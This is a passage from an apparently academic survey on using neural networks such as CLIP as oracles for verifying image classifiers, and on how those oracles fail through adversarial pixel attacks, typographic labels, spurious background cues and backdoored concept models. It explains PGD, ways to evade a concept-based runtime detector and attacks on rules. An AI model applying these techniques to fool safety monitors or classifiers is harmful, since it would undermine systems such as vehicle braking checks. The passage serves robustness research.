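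False alarms, by contrast, can make a correct $f$ fail verification. An oracle that raises a false alarm on one in a thousand random test photographs loses little measured accuracy. But a single false alarm anywhere in $B$ blocks the proof if $f$ correctly ignores it, and a complete solver will find it given enough time. A correct $f$ can therefore be verified on all of $B$ only if the oracle raises no false alarms there, even on images that no camera would ever take.

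For proofs over boxes of embeddings, it isn't clear what the oracle's accuracy would mean. If a point in such a box matches no photograph, a person has no image to judge, so $h$ has no value there. If the solver returns that point as a violation of "wheels > ears", nobody can determine whether the classifier or the concept direction is at fault.

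## Adversarial examples against the oracle

An oracle that is right about almost every test photograph can still be wrong about a copy of one with changes too small to see. Image classifiers are known to have such adversarial examples, and an oracle is also a neural network. These images may be very rare among ordinary photographs, but attackers and solvers both search for them.

### How a small change flips a strength predicate

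The predicate "wheels > ears" holds for an image $x$ when the score difference

$$s(x) = \cos\big(g_{img}(x), a\big) - \cos\big(g_{img}(x), b\big)$$

is positive, where $a$ is the concept direction for wheels and $b$ the one for ears. To break the predicate on a photograph of a truck, an attacker has to push $s$ below zero without changing any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$.

For a small change $\delta$, the score difference is roughly linear:

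$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}.$$

The most damaging $\delta$ sets each $\delta_i$ to either $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, whichever makes its own term negative. All the terms then pull in the same direction, and $s$ falls by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The sum can be large even if every term is tiny. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of CLIP. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and the gradient's entries have an average absolute value of 0.0001. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, one step on the usual scale of 256 shades, $s$ can fall by about $150{,}528 \times 0.0001 / 255 \approx 0.059$. If the truck scores 0.24 for wheels and 0.21 for ears, the gap is 0.03, and about half of the permitted change is enough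 to reverse it.

Random noise of the same size would almost never do this. If a coin toss decides the sign of each $\delta_i$, most of the terms cancel, and $s$ typically moves by only $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.0001 / 255$, or about 0.00015, which is nearly 400 times less. An oracle can therefore look stable when engineers test it on slightly noisy photographs.

The linear approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so attackers usually take several small steps. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value a little in the harmful direction. It then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which are public for CLIP.

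*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) describes the same effect in the embedding space. If all embeddings are scaled to length one and the image's embedding shifts by $\Delta r$, the score difference changes by $(\hat a - \hat b) \cdot \Delta r$. Only the part of the shift along the line between the two concepts affects this predicate, so the attacker only needs to move the truck's embedding a short way from "wheels" towards "ears", without making the truck look like a dog in every respect.

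### How exposed CLIP is

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 15 image datasets with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. With changes of up to $\varepsilon = 1/255$, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64.90% to 2.69%, with zero accuracy on ten of the datasets. Cui and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's attacks on 16 datasets and allowed changes of up to $2/255$, which reduced average accuracy from 65.60% to 0.35%.

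These are figures for classification, which is easier to attack than a single strength predicate. A classifier with a thousand classes fails if any of 999 wrong captions scores higher than the right one, while an attack on "wheels > ears" has to make one particular concept score higher than another. Datasets with few classes give some idea of how much the extra classes help the attacker. STL-10 has ten classes, nine of which are also in RIVAL10, and CLIP classifies 97% of its unaltered pictures correctly. Under attack, this fell to 16.23% at $1/255$ and 0.12% at $2/255$. PatchCamelyon has only two classes, tissue with and without tumour, so CLIP's decision there has the same form as a strength predicate. CLIP's accuracy under attack was zero on this dataset. But it was close to guessing even on the unaltered images, with 52.26% correct, so the gaps between its scores for the two classes were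 probably very small before the attack.

Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring the predicates themselves. However, they aimed their attack at ResNet18's predicted class and read the concepts from ResNet18's embedding. They altered the truck photographs in RIVAL10 by up to $8/255$ and measured how often each predicate still held. This frequency changed for most predicates, including most of those relevant to trucks, such as "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long-snout". A few, such as "rectangular > horns" and "long > ears", changed by at most five percentage points.

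Using another vision-language model doesn't solve the problem. Cui and colleagues also tested SigLIP and CoCa, two models that match images and texts in a similar way, on finding the right caption for a photograph. SigLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.3% of the photographs, but for only 1.0% after PGD at $2/255$. CoCa's score fell from 89.1% to 6.9%.

Ignoring the oracle whenever it is unsure does not reliably catch the attacks, because CLIP often becomes more confident under attack. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, and saw the same trend on other datasets. This makes sense, because an attack like PGD keeps pushing after the prediction has flipped. A large gap between "ears" and "wheels" is therefore no sign that the picture is genuine.

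### Training CLIP to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and adjust the network until it withstands them. Two such methods have become the standard comparisons for CLIP. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two training objectives side by side. Both methods retrain only the image encoder, whose weights are $\theta$ below.

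TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labelled images. It solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to the caption for the correct class $y$, out of the captions for all classes. The inner maximum finds the change that hurts the correct caption most, and the outer minimum adjusts the encoder so that this change does less harm.

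FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, doesn't use labels or captions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| g_{CLIP}(x) - g_\theta(x+\delta) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $g_{CLIP}$ is the original image encoder. FARE trains the new encoder to give the altered image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the unaltered one. This suits an oracle better in principle, because the concept directions and anything else built on CLIP's embeddings should still work with the new encoder.

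The table gives average accuracies from Dong and colleagues for $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and from Cui and colleagues for $\varepsilon = 2/255$. The last row shows the best new method in each paper. Dong and colleagues' method also trains against attacks on broader categories, such as "canine" for "wolf". Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, penalises shifts in an image's embedding most heavily in the directions in which small changes to a text would move the text's embedding.

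| Image encoder | Unaltered, 15 datasets | Attacked at 1/255 | Unaltered, 16 datasets | Attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.90% | 2.69% | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% | 49.20% | 26.33% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.18% | 57.09% | 29.34% |
| Best new method | 62.49% | 43.85% | 59.60% | 35.09% |

(Dong and colleagues give 43.18% for the same model in another table, but their results for the individual datasets average to 43.85%.)

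This is a large improvement, and the newer methods lose much less accuracy on unaltered images. But the best model at $1/255$ still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. A larger model helps somewhat. With the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, TRAG reached 70.78% on unaltered images and 49.54% at $2/255$. The gain shrinks quickly under stronger attacks. When Dong and colleagues took a TeCoA model trained for changes of $1/255$ and raised the attack to $4/255$, its accuracy under PGD fell from 38.91% to 8.38%. Their own method, trained for $4/255$, reached only 14.71% under AutoAttack at that size, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 38.75%.

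Losing accuracy on unaltered images is a serious problem for an oracle, because it makes more errors on ordinary photographs even when there is no attacker. The loss is also uneven across datasets, which the averages don't show. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, TeCoA reduced CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images from 52.07% to 26.59%.

Retraining also changes what the oracle measures. Cui and colleagues compared each retrained encoder's embeddings of unaltered images with those of the original CLIP. The distances they found correspond to an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 for FARE, 0.88 for TRAG and 0.78 for TeCoA. Engineers who replace CLIP with a robust version would therefore have to refit the affine map and repeat the statistical checks on *rep*.

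It is also unclear how well robustness for classes carries over to concepts. Dong and colleagues attacked a TeCoA model on broad categories, such as "equine" instead of "horse" or "zebra". Its accuracy under attack was 47.20%, compared with 57.13% for the version of their method that trains on both specific classes and broad categories. "Metallic" is less like a class name than "equine" is, so the figures in the table may be too optimistic for strength predicates.

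CLIP's text encoder has similar weaknesses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used CLIP to sort news texts by topic and let an attacker change one character. Accuracy under attack was 44.5%, and they raised it to 63.3% by applying FARE's idea to text. In each training step they tried 50 random positions in a sentence, chose the most harmful one, and tried 50 random characters there. They excluded changes that create a new English word, because without this restriction the model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% with FARE alone to 65.5%. Only models whose image and text encoders were both robust withstood attacks on both images and text.

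This matters less for *rep* than it might seem, because engineers write the captions once, before anything runs, and an attacker who controls only the camera image cannot change them. A misspelling of the concept's name could still do harm, because it would appear in all of the roughly seventy caption templates and averaging over them would not remove the error.

### Words written in the picture

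A *typographic attack* needs only a pen, while the attacks so far need the network's weights and a computer. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show a photograph next to a copy with the word "tiger" written on it, and explain that such a label can make CLIP classify the picture as a tiger. They credit the demonstration to Goh and colleagues, who published it in 2021, the same year as CLIP.

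Joseph and colleagues trace the weakness to CLIP's joint training on images and text. Captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front or the title on a book cover. CLIP therefore learns to match a picture of the word "tiger" with captions about tigers, much as it does a picture of the animal.

The limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel value doesn't cover this attack, since writing changes a few pixels by much more than $\varepsilon$. TeCoA and FARE train only against changes within the limit, so they are unlikely to help much. A proof of local robustness would not cover the attack either.

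Concept directions look especially vulnerable because they come from captions that contain the concept's name. An attacker could try to raise the strength of "ears" in a picture of a truck by writing "ears" on the truck. The same error might even occur without an attacker, since a pet-food company's van may well have the word "dog" on its side. Making the oracle ignore writing would cause other problems, because the word "STOP" is part of a stop sign.

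Joseph and colleagues list several earlier defences: a learned transformation of CLIP's output, retraining on artificial examples of the attack, and a learned token placed before the class name, which leaves the model unchanged. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks CLIP's internal activity down into many features, only some of which are active at a time. They suppressed features that respond to writing in the image. This worked best in the middle layers, and they report better results than earlier defences. Anyone using the method on an oracle would need to test for side effects, because suppressing the features for writing would presumably weaken the concept "text", which *rep* already represents badly.

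### Attacks on concept layers

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier with an oracle of sorts built in. It first scores an image for a list of concepts that people have named, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The scores come from learned detectors inside $f$, like those that Dankworth and colleagues attach to hidden layers, so attacks on them give some idea of how such detectors can fail.

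Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, looked for small changes to an image that alter the concept scores but not the predicted class. One of their datasets, CUB, has photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Another has knee X-rays with ten medical concepts, such as the size of bone spurs. They ran the attacks on 500 random test images from each dataset, skipping images that the model already misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly.

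On CUB, attacks could erase 66% of the concepts they targeted when the model had learned concepts and classes together, and 56% when it had learned the concepts first. Attacks could also introduce false concepts, about a third as many as the image originally had, while keeping at least 92% of the original ones. An attack that erased and introduced concepts at once left very little of the original description. For the model that had learned concepts and classes together, the overlap between the concepts before and after this attack was 0.20, measured as the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appeared in either set.

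An ordinary attack that didn't use the concept scores erased only 1% of the concepts on CUB. Widespread concept errors therefore require a deliberate attack on the concepts, not just any small disturbance. Adversarial training on the concept scores reduced erasure to 23% on CUB and to 1% on the X-rays, where the test counted only large changes in a concept's value.

Opsahl and Antun (2024) did the reverse in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*. They changed the class while keeping every concept prediction the same. They ran PGD against the class and checked at each step whether any concept prediction was about to change. If one was, they found the pixels responsible and cancelled or reversed the changes there. This succeeded on 57.4% of the CUB test images, compared with 16.2% for plain PGD.

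The class depends only on the concepts, but an attack can change the class without changing which concepts a person would say are present. This is possible because the final layer usually receives each concept as a score, such as 0.7, while a person sees only "present" or "absent". Many scores can move a little without crossing the threshold, and together they can change the class. The CUB result probably exaggerates the problem, because the models had barely learned the concepts. On about half of the images, the models got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. Opsahl and Antun also made artificial datasets of coloured shapes, on which the models did learn the concepts. There the attack succeeded on 35.5% of images with five concepts and 26.6% with nine, only about four percentage points more than plain PGD.

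Sridhar (2026) reports in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* that, for a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species, the smallest change in the concept scores that altered the class had a length of 0.46, less than half the distance between 0 and 1 for a single concept. Sridhar also reports a training method that increases this length to over 4,200. That can't be a real safety margin, because two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 are never more than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. The formula requires the new class to win by a fixed amount, so making all the weights of the final layer smaller would inflate the result without changing any predictions. Something like this may have happened here. The calculation also covers only changes to concept scores, not how hard it is to cause them by changing pixels.

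For the rule "predict truck implies wheels > ears", the dangerous attack makes $f$ classify a dog as a truck and also raises the score for wheels. Nothing in these experiments suggests that doing both at once would be hard.

An attacker who can interfere with training has further options. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied classifiers that explain a decision by pointing to similar parts of stored example pictures. They replaced the examples in a bird classifier with pictures of cars, and it still recognised bird species with 85% accuracy. They also planted a hidden trigger in a skin lesion classifier. When the trigger appeared in an image, the diagnosis changed but the explanation stayed the same. Xie and colleagues proposed sharing specification networks through public repositories, and anyone who downloads such a network would have to trust whoever trained it.

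### Attackers at run time and solvers during verification

An outside attacker can reach the oracle if it runs as a monitor while the system operates. For example, the runtime detector from Hu and colleagues flags images with suspicious predicate patterns. It compares an image's results on 324 predicates with two stored patterns for the predicted class, one from clean images and one from attacked images that ResNet18 wrongly put in that class.

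The detector flagged 67.8% of the images attacked with PGD at $8/255$, but also 20.8% of the clean ones. A simpler one-step attack was easier to detect. The detector flagged 74.0% of those attacked images and 5.7% of the clean ones. It flagged only 9.7% of the images attacked with a version of PGD that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, but this attack did little harm, since ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly.

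The results for ordinary misclassifications are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues report an overall figure of about 80% for both kinds of error, but their table lists a total of 16.3% for misclassifications. That total can't be the average of the rates for the separate classes, which all lie between 50% and 100%. The test also had only about 40 misclassified images, or four per class. For horses and similar animals, the detector flagged half of the misclassified images and over 90% of the correctly classified ones.

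More importantly, the attacks in this experiment targeted ResNet18's class and were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can include the concept scores in PGD's objective, as Sinha and colleagues did with concept bottleneck models. A robust version of CLIP would help little, because the detector reads the concepts from ResNet18's embedding through the affine map. Hu and colleagues chose this design because they consider CLIP too slow to run alongside the system. The attacker therefore only has to manipulate ResNet18's encoder, and ResNet18 got every image wrong under PGD at $8/255$. A monitor with its own image encoder, like the one Kapoor and colleagues use for robots, would at least force the attacker to fool two networks with the same image.

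A verifier can find adversarial examples without any attacker. For example, the solver can return an empty road with a faint pattern that triggers $g$. This is a spurious counterexample to the braking rule, and the pattern may never occur on a real road.

Solvers and attackers also look for different errors. An attacker who wants a car to drive past a stop sign needs an image of a sign that both $f$ and $g$ miss. The solver never returns such an image, so retraining $g$ on the solver's false alarms does not protect against this attacker.

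A proof still limits an attacker if $B$ includes the altered images. The bound from $g$'s miss rate then covers attacks too, so its value depends on how well $g$ detects signs under attack. If $g$ detected them only as often as the original CLIP classifies images correctly at $1/255$, the proof would guarantee braking at about 3% of the signs. If $g$ were as robust as the best model from Dong and colleagues, the proof would guarantee braking at about 44%.

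When the scope is a box of embeddings, as in the RIVAL10 case study, the solver doesn't search over images at all. After the length of the embedding cancels, "wheels > ears" is a linear condition on the 512 entries of $w$, so the sum from the gradient argument is no longer an approximation. If one ignores the conditions on the predicted class, the furthest the comparison can move from its value at the centre of the box is exactly

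$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} r_i\,|c_i|,$$

where $r_i$ is half the width of the box for entry $i$, and $c_i$ is the weight of that entry in the comparison. The solver can set all 512 entries to their worst values at once, which is probably a large part of why the wide boxes produced such big violations. Adversarial training of CLIP offers no direct protection here, because the image encoder that it makes robust is not part of the query.

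## Spurious cues that the oracle takes for concepts

An oracle can also be wrong about unaltered photographs, because it may have learned a spurious cue, such as the snow that usually surrounds a polar bear, instead of the concept. The mistake appears only on pictures that contain just the cue or just the concept.

### When both networks use the same cue

Many stop signs have a white line painted across the road in front of them. Suppose that $f$ has learned to brake at these lines, and that the specification network $g$ has learned to detect the same lines. Let $\ell(x)$ be true when the image $x$ contains a stop line. Then

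$$f(x) = \text{decelerate} \iff \ell(x), \qquad g(x) = \text{yes} \iff \ell(x),$$

and the rule "if $g$ detects a stop sign, $f$ brakes" holds for every possible image. The verifier returns a correct proof. This isn't vacuous satisfaction either, because $g$ outputs "yes" on nearly every photograph of a stop sign. But when workers put up a temporary stop sign on an open stretch of road, there is no line, and the car drives past.

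It is better if only one of the networks uses the cue, because its mistakes can then break the rule. If $f$ brakes at lines but $g$ detects signs, the roadworks sign is a genuine counterexample. If $g$ detects lines and $f$ is correct, a line at a traffic light produces a spurious counterexample. If both networks use the cue, $f$ brakes at the traffic light too, so neither kind of mistake breaks the rule.

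A shared cue can hide all of $f$'s errors from a test. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 photographed stop signs have no line, and each network misses 20 signs. If the networks' errors were independent, $g$ would detect about 98% of the signs that $f$ misses, so checking the photographs would reveal 19 or 20 violations. If both networks rely on the line, they miss the same 20 signs and the check reveals none. Each network is 98% accurate in both cases, so measuring their accuracy separately would not show the difference.

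Two networks can pick up the same cue just by learning from similar photographs, whereas an attacker has to work to find an image that fools both. Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data, but this helps only if those data lack the cue, and two collections of road photographs will probably both contain stop lines. The bound from $g$'s miss rate still holds, so $f$ fails on no more than 2% of signs like those in the test, but both networks could miss every sign in a country that doesn't paint stop lines.

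### Polar bears on grass

CLIP seems to use such cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset to measure them in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sharing observations of nature, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured how accurately one version of CLIP recognised each species against each background, and kept the 45 species for which accuracy varied by more than 5%. For each of these species, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group (7,174 photographs in total) and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group (5,926).

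This version of CLIP recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. Over all species, it fell from 67.13% to 36.95%.

The overall gap for this model is probably inflated, because its own mistakes determined the two groups. Choosing the best and worst background for each species would produce a gap even if accuracy varied between backgrounds only by chance. The other twenty CLIP models in the study are a fairer test, and their gaps ranged from 9.39 to 24.20 points. Gaps were generally smaller for larger models and for models trained on more carefully selected data, but training on more data did not reliably reduce them.

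These models differ in architecture and training data, but the same backgrounds cause errors in all of them. An engineer who uses one CLIP model to check another therefore shouldn't expect their errors to be independent. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were much less affected, which is some reason to choose an oracle of a different type from $f$. However, ImageNet classifiers may rely on other spurious cues that CounterAnimal was not designed to expose.

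### How much of the gap comes from the background

The hard photographs may also be hard for reasons other than the background. A vulture in a tree has its wings folded, and branches may hide part of it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the background matters by cutting out the animal with a segmentation model, placing it on plain grey, and cropping and enlarging the result. For a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14), the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the background. They conclude that backgrounds are a factor but perhaps not the main one.

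They also report a much smaller reduction, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline of the animal as an extra input. AlphaCLIP still receives the background, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of removing it. In the grey-background test, cropping enlarges the animal, which may account for some of the 6.5-point improvement.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined individual mistakes instead. Their method groups image patches with similar embeddings into clusters, blocks CLIP from using each cluster in turn, and measures how much the image's similarity to the caption falls. These drops give a map of the regions that matter for the prediction. They counted an error as background-driven if the map for the wrong class lay mainly on the background.

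A mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Errors driven by the background made up 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. That is about 2.0% of all easy photographs and about 3.4% of all hard ones, so these errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Most mistakes (60.4% over the whole dataset) were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

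This method probably underestimates the role of backgrounds, because it counts only errors. Suppose CLIP can't distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah by its coat and relies on the surrounding forest. It classifies a jaguar in the forest correctly. On open ground, it labels the jaguar a cheetah, and the map may cover only the animal. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar species, although CLIP erred because the forest was missing. In one photograph they show, CLIP correctly classifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, because of the water. Such correct answers raise an oracle's measured accuracy without showing that it detects the concept.

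The masking experiment gives a better estimate of the effect's size, since it measures how accuracy changes when the background disappears. By that measure, backgrounds account for at most about four-tenths of CounterAnimal's gap. Researchers still use the dataset to study reliance on backgrounds. For example, *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, uses the common backgrounds for training and the uncommon ones for testing. Pose and other differences will also contribute to a drop in accuracy on that test.

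Neither criticism shows that CLIP ignores backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues applied their grey-background method to a set of images with misleading backgrounds, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 17.6% to 60.4%. It reached 68.0% when they used the correct label to choose which object to keep. Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in twenty settings. CLIP's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have damaged some objects, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole drop either.

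COVAR also has versions in which the object appears at different sizes. Varying the size raised the background-driven share of errors from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model and lowered its accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0%. To warn the driver early, a car needs to detect a stop sign while the sign is still far away and small in the image. If these results carry over to road signs, an oracle based on CLIP would depend most on the surroundings in those images.

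### Ambiguous words and repeated captions

A concept direction in CLIP comes from words, so it also reflects how people write captions. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) examined LAION-2B, a dataset of captioned images used to train CLIP models. About half of the images contained writing, and about 30% of the words in the captions also appeared in the picture. This overlap makes typographic attacks possible, and it can also cause errors on ordinary pictures that contain writing.

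Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for errors of this kind systematically. Like Joseph and colleagues, they obtained features from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder. They then estimated how much each feature contributes to the similarity $y$ between an image and a caption. If $a_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, the contribution is roughly

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

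which approximates how far $y$ would fall if the feature were switched off.

For each ImageNet class, researchers recorded how much each feature usually contributed on images of that class. They then took images from other classes that CLIP still matched strongly to the class name, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. People inspected the flagged cases and found more than 220 failures of four kinds.

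Some of CLIP's failures came from ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Others came from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", which can match pictures related to only one of its parts. Writing in the image and spurious cues also caused failures. Dreyer and colleagues measured whether better captions helped CLIP score the right images above the misleading ones. The table gives the change in AUROC, where an AUROC of 0.5 means guessing.

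| Source of the failure | Cases | Change with caption templates | Change with a fuller class description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 |
| Spurious cues | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

Mangal and colleagues average about seventy templates for each concept. Dreyer and colleagues' results suggest that averaging won't settle which meaning of a word CLIP uses, although they tried only three templates. Several RIVAL10 attributes are ambiguous, since maize also has ears, planes have tails and cars have horns. "The ears of an animal" would probably be a safer caption than "ears". But neither remedy improved the results for spurious cues, which makes sense because a clearer caption doesn't change what usually surrounds the object in training photographs.

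Engineers could avoid the ambiguity of words by training a linear detector on labelled images. When Dreyer and colleagues compared the two approaches, linear classifiers handled ambiguous words and writing better than captions did, but they were more vulnerable to spurious cues in the dataset.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions to distinguish melanomas from other lesions. The classifier learned to treat a reddish tint as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma. When they added red to the test images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. If an oracle and a diagnostic network both used the tint, they would miss many of the same melanomas.

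Dankworth and colleagues object that CLIP confuses similar shapes, such as a circle and an octagon. They don't test this, and the results on ambiguous words don't settle it, since "octagon" is not ambiguous. They also object that the CLIP construction reads concepts from one layer, although simple features such as colour and shape may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later. Their own detectors can use different layers. On purpose-made test images, these detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.988 for "octagonal" and at least 0.967 for "circle". F1 combines missed detections with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

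### Traffic signs with coloured rectangles

Dankworth and colleagues also planted a spurious cue themselves. They trained five types of image classifier on German traffic signs, then trained the same types on copies of the signs with a coloured rectangle pasted on the left, in a different colour for each class. The rectangle covered 5 by 5 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, and its colour alone was enough to identify the sign.

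The specification had eight rules, such as

$$\text{stop sign} \iff \text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \wedge \text{STOP symbol}.$$

One rule is a longer version of "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Linear detectors on the hidden layers of each network supplied the concepts. To train the detectors, Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 pictures with every combination of shape, colour and symbol, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. Among real signs, only stop signs are octagonal or have the word "STOP", so a detector trained on real signs alone could use either feature in place of the other.

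*Rule compliance* is the fraction of rules that hold, averaged over the images. The table compares it with F1 for classifying the original signs, which have no rectangles.

| Network | F1, normal training | F1, trained with rectangles | Compliance, normal training | Compliance, trained with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.937 | 0.925 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
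| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 | 0.941 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.827 | 0.869 |

Four of the networks came to depend on the rectangles and did much worse without them, but their rule compliance hardly changed. The vision transformer even complied more often after learning from rectangles, although it could barely recognise the real signs, so someone who chose between the two transformers by compliance would pick the wrong one.

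Dankworth and colleagues themselves warn that a rule can hold vacuously, and that a network can satisfy a rule without using the concepts to make its decision. They therefore don't use compliance as their main measure.

The paper's results for VGG-16 contain an even clearer case, which it doesn't discuss. Retraining the normal VGG-16 on adversarial examples broke its detectors for symbols such as "STOP", which weren't updated to match the changed network. Their average F1 fell from 0.653 to 0.015, yet compliance rose from 0.910 to 0.956, probably because the symbol detectors now almost never fired. A rule like the one for stop signs then fails only on images that the network classifies as stop signs, and most images show some other sign.

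### Attacks on the rules themselves

The main purpose of the experiment was to attack rules instead of classes. An attack like PGD needs a gradient, and a rule that is either true or false doesn't provide one. Dankworth and colleagues therefore gave each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, based on the network's confidence. Two statements joined by "and" take the smaller of their two values, so if "red" is 0.9 and "octagonal" is 0.7, "red and octagonal" is 0.7. PGD can then change the image to make the rules less true, an attack they call R↓, or more true, which they call R↑.

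R↓ reduced compliance on normally trained networks from 0.937 to 0.212 for LeNet-5 and from 0.827 to 0.272 for the vision transformer, but only from 0.910 to 0.879 for VGG-16. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of the full range, about 77 of 256 shades. That is nearly ten times the limit in Hu and colleagues' experiments and enough to change the apparent colour of a sign, so the concept itself may have changed in some of the "violations".

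R↑ is more informative about a network used as a specification, although Dankworth and colleagues included it mainly as a control. It raised compliance to between 0.982 and 1.0 on all five normally trained networks, but another of their tables shows that the networks misclassified between 86.5% and 100% of the same images. VGG-16 misclassified nearly all of them while satisfying nearly every rule. The attack probably achieved this by suppressing the concepts and classes that the rules mention, which is easier than making the network recognise the sign.

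They then retrained the networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. These are the F1 scores on the original signs for the networks that had learned from rectangles:

| Network | Before retraining | Retrained with PGD on the class | Retrained with R↓ | Retrained with R↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
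| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

Dankworth and colleagues conclude that attacking the rules removes the bias better than attacking the class, especially in the larger networks. The advantage is small, and for ResNet-8 and VGG-16 it is within the variation between training runs, so the best evidence is the vision transformer. Nearly all of the recovery also occurred with R↑, the attack that pushes the rules in the wrong direction. Perhaps any large change to the pixels makes the rectangle's colour unreliable, so that the network has to learn the sign. The clean half of the training set may also have helped, but the comparison did not include a network retrained on clean images alone.

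In the transformer that had learned from rectangles, retraining with R↓ raised F1 from 0.132 to 0.939 but lowered compliance, the network's score on the specification, from 0.869 to 0.830.

In a position paper a year earlier, Dankworth and colleagues had predicted that attacks on rules would produce especially informative training examples. The later results support this only weakly. On normal signs, R↓ and PGD gave similar accuracy, and networks retrained with PGD generally resisted PGD better. The evidence was somewhat better for a language model used to find security flaws in code. Retraining on ordinary adversarial examples reduced its F1 from 0.569 to 0.423, while retraining on examples that changed the truth of a rule raised it to 0.587, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

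A pasted rectangle is also an unusually simple cue, because it always appears in the same place and an attack can recolour it without changing the sign. Dankworth and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on realistic cues. Snow behind a polar bear, for instance, can cover most of the picture and varies from one photograph to the next.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic have studied a more general version of this problem. Their systems predict concepts from an image, then apply logical rules to those concepts to get an answer. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues say such a system takes a *reasoning shortcut* when it gives accurate answers using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

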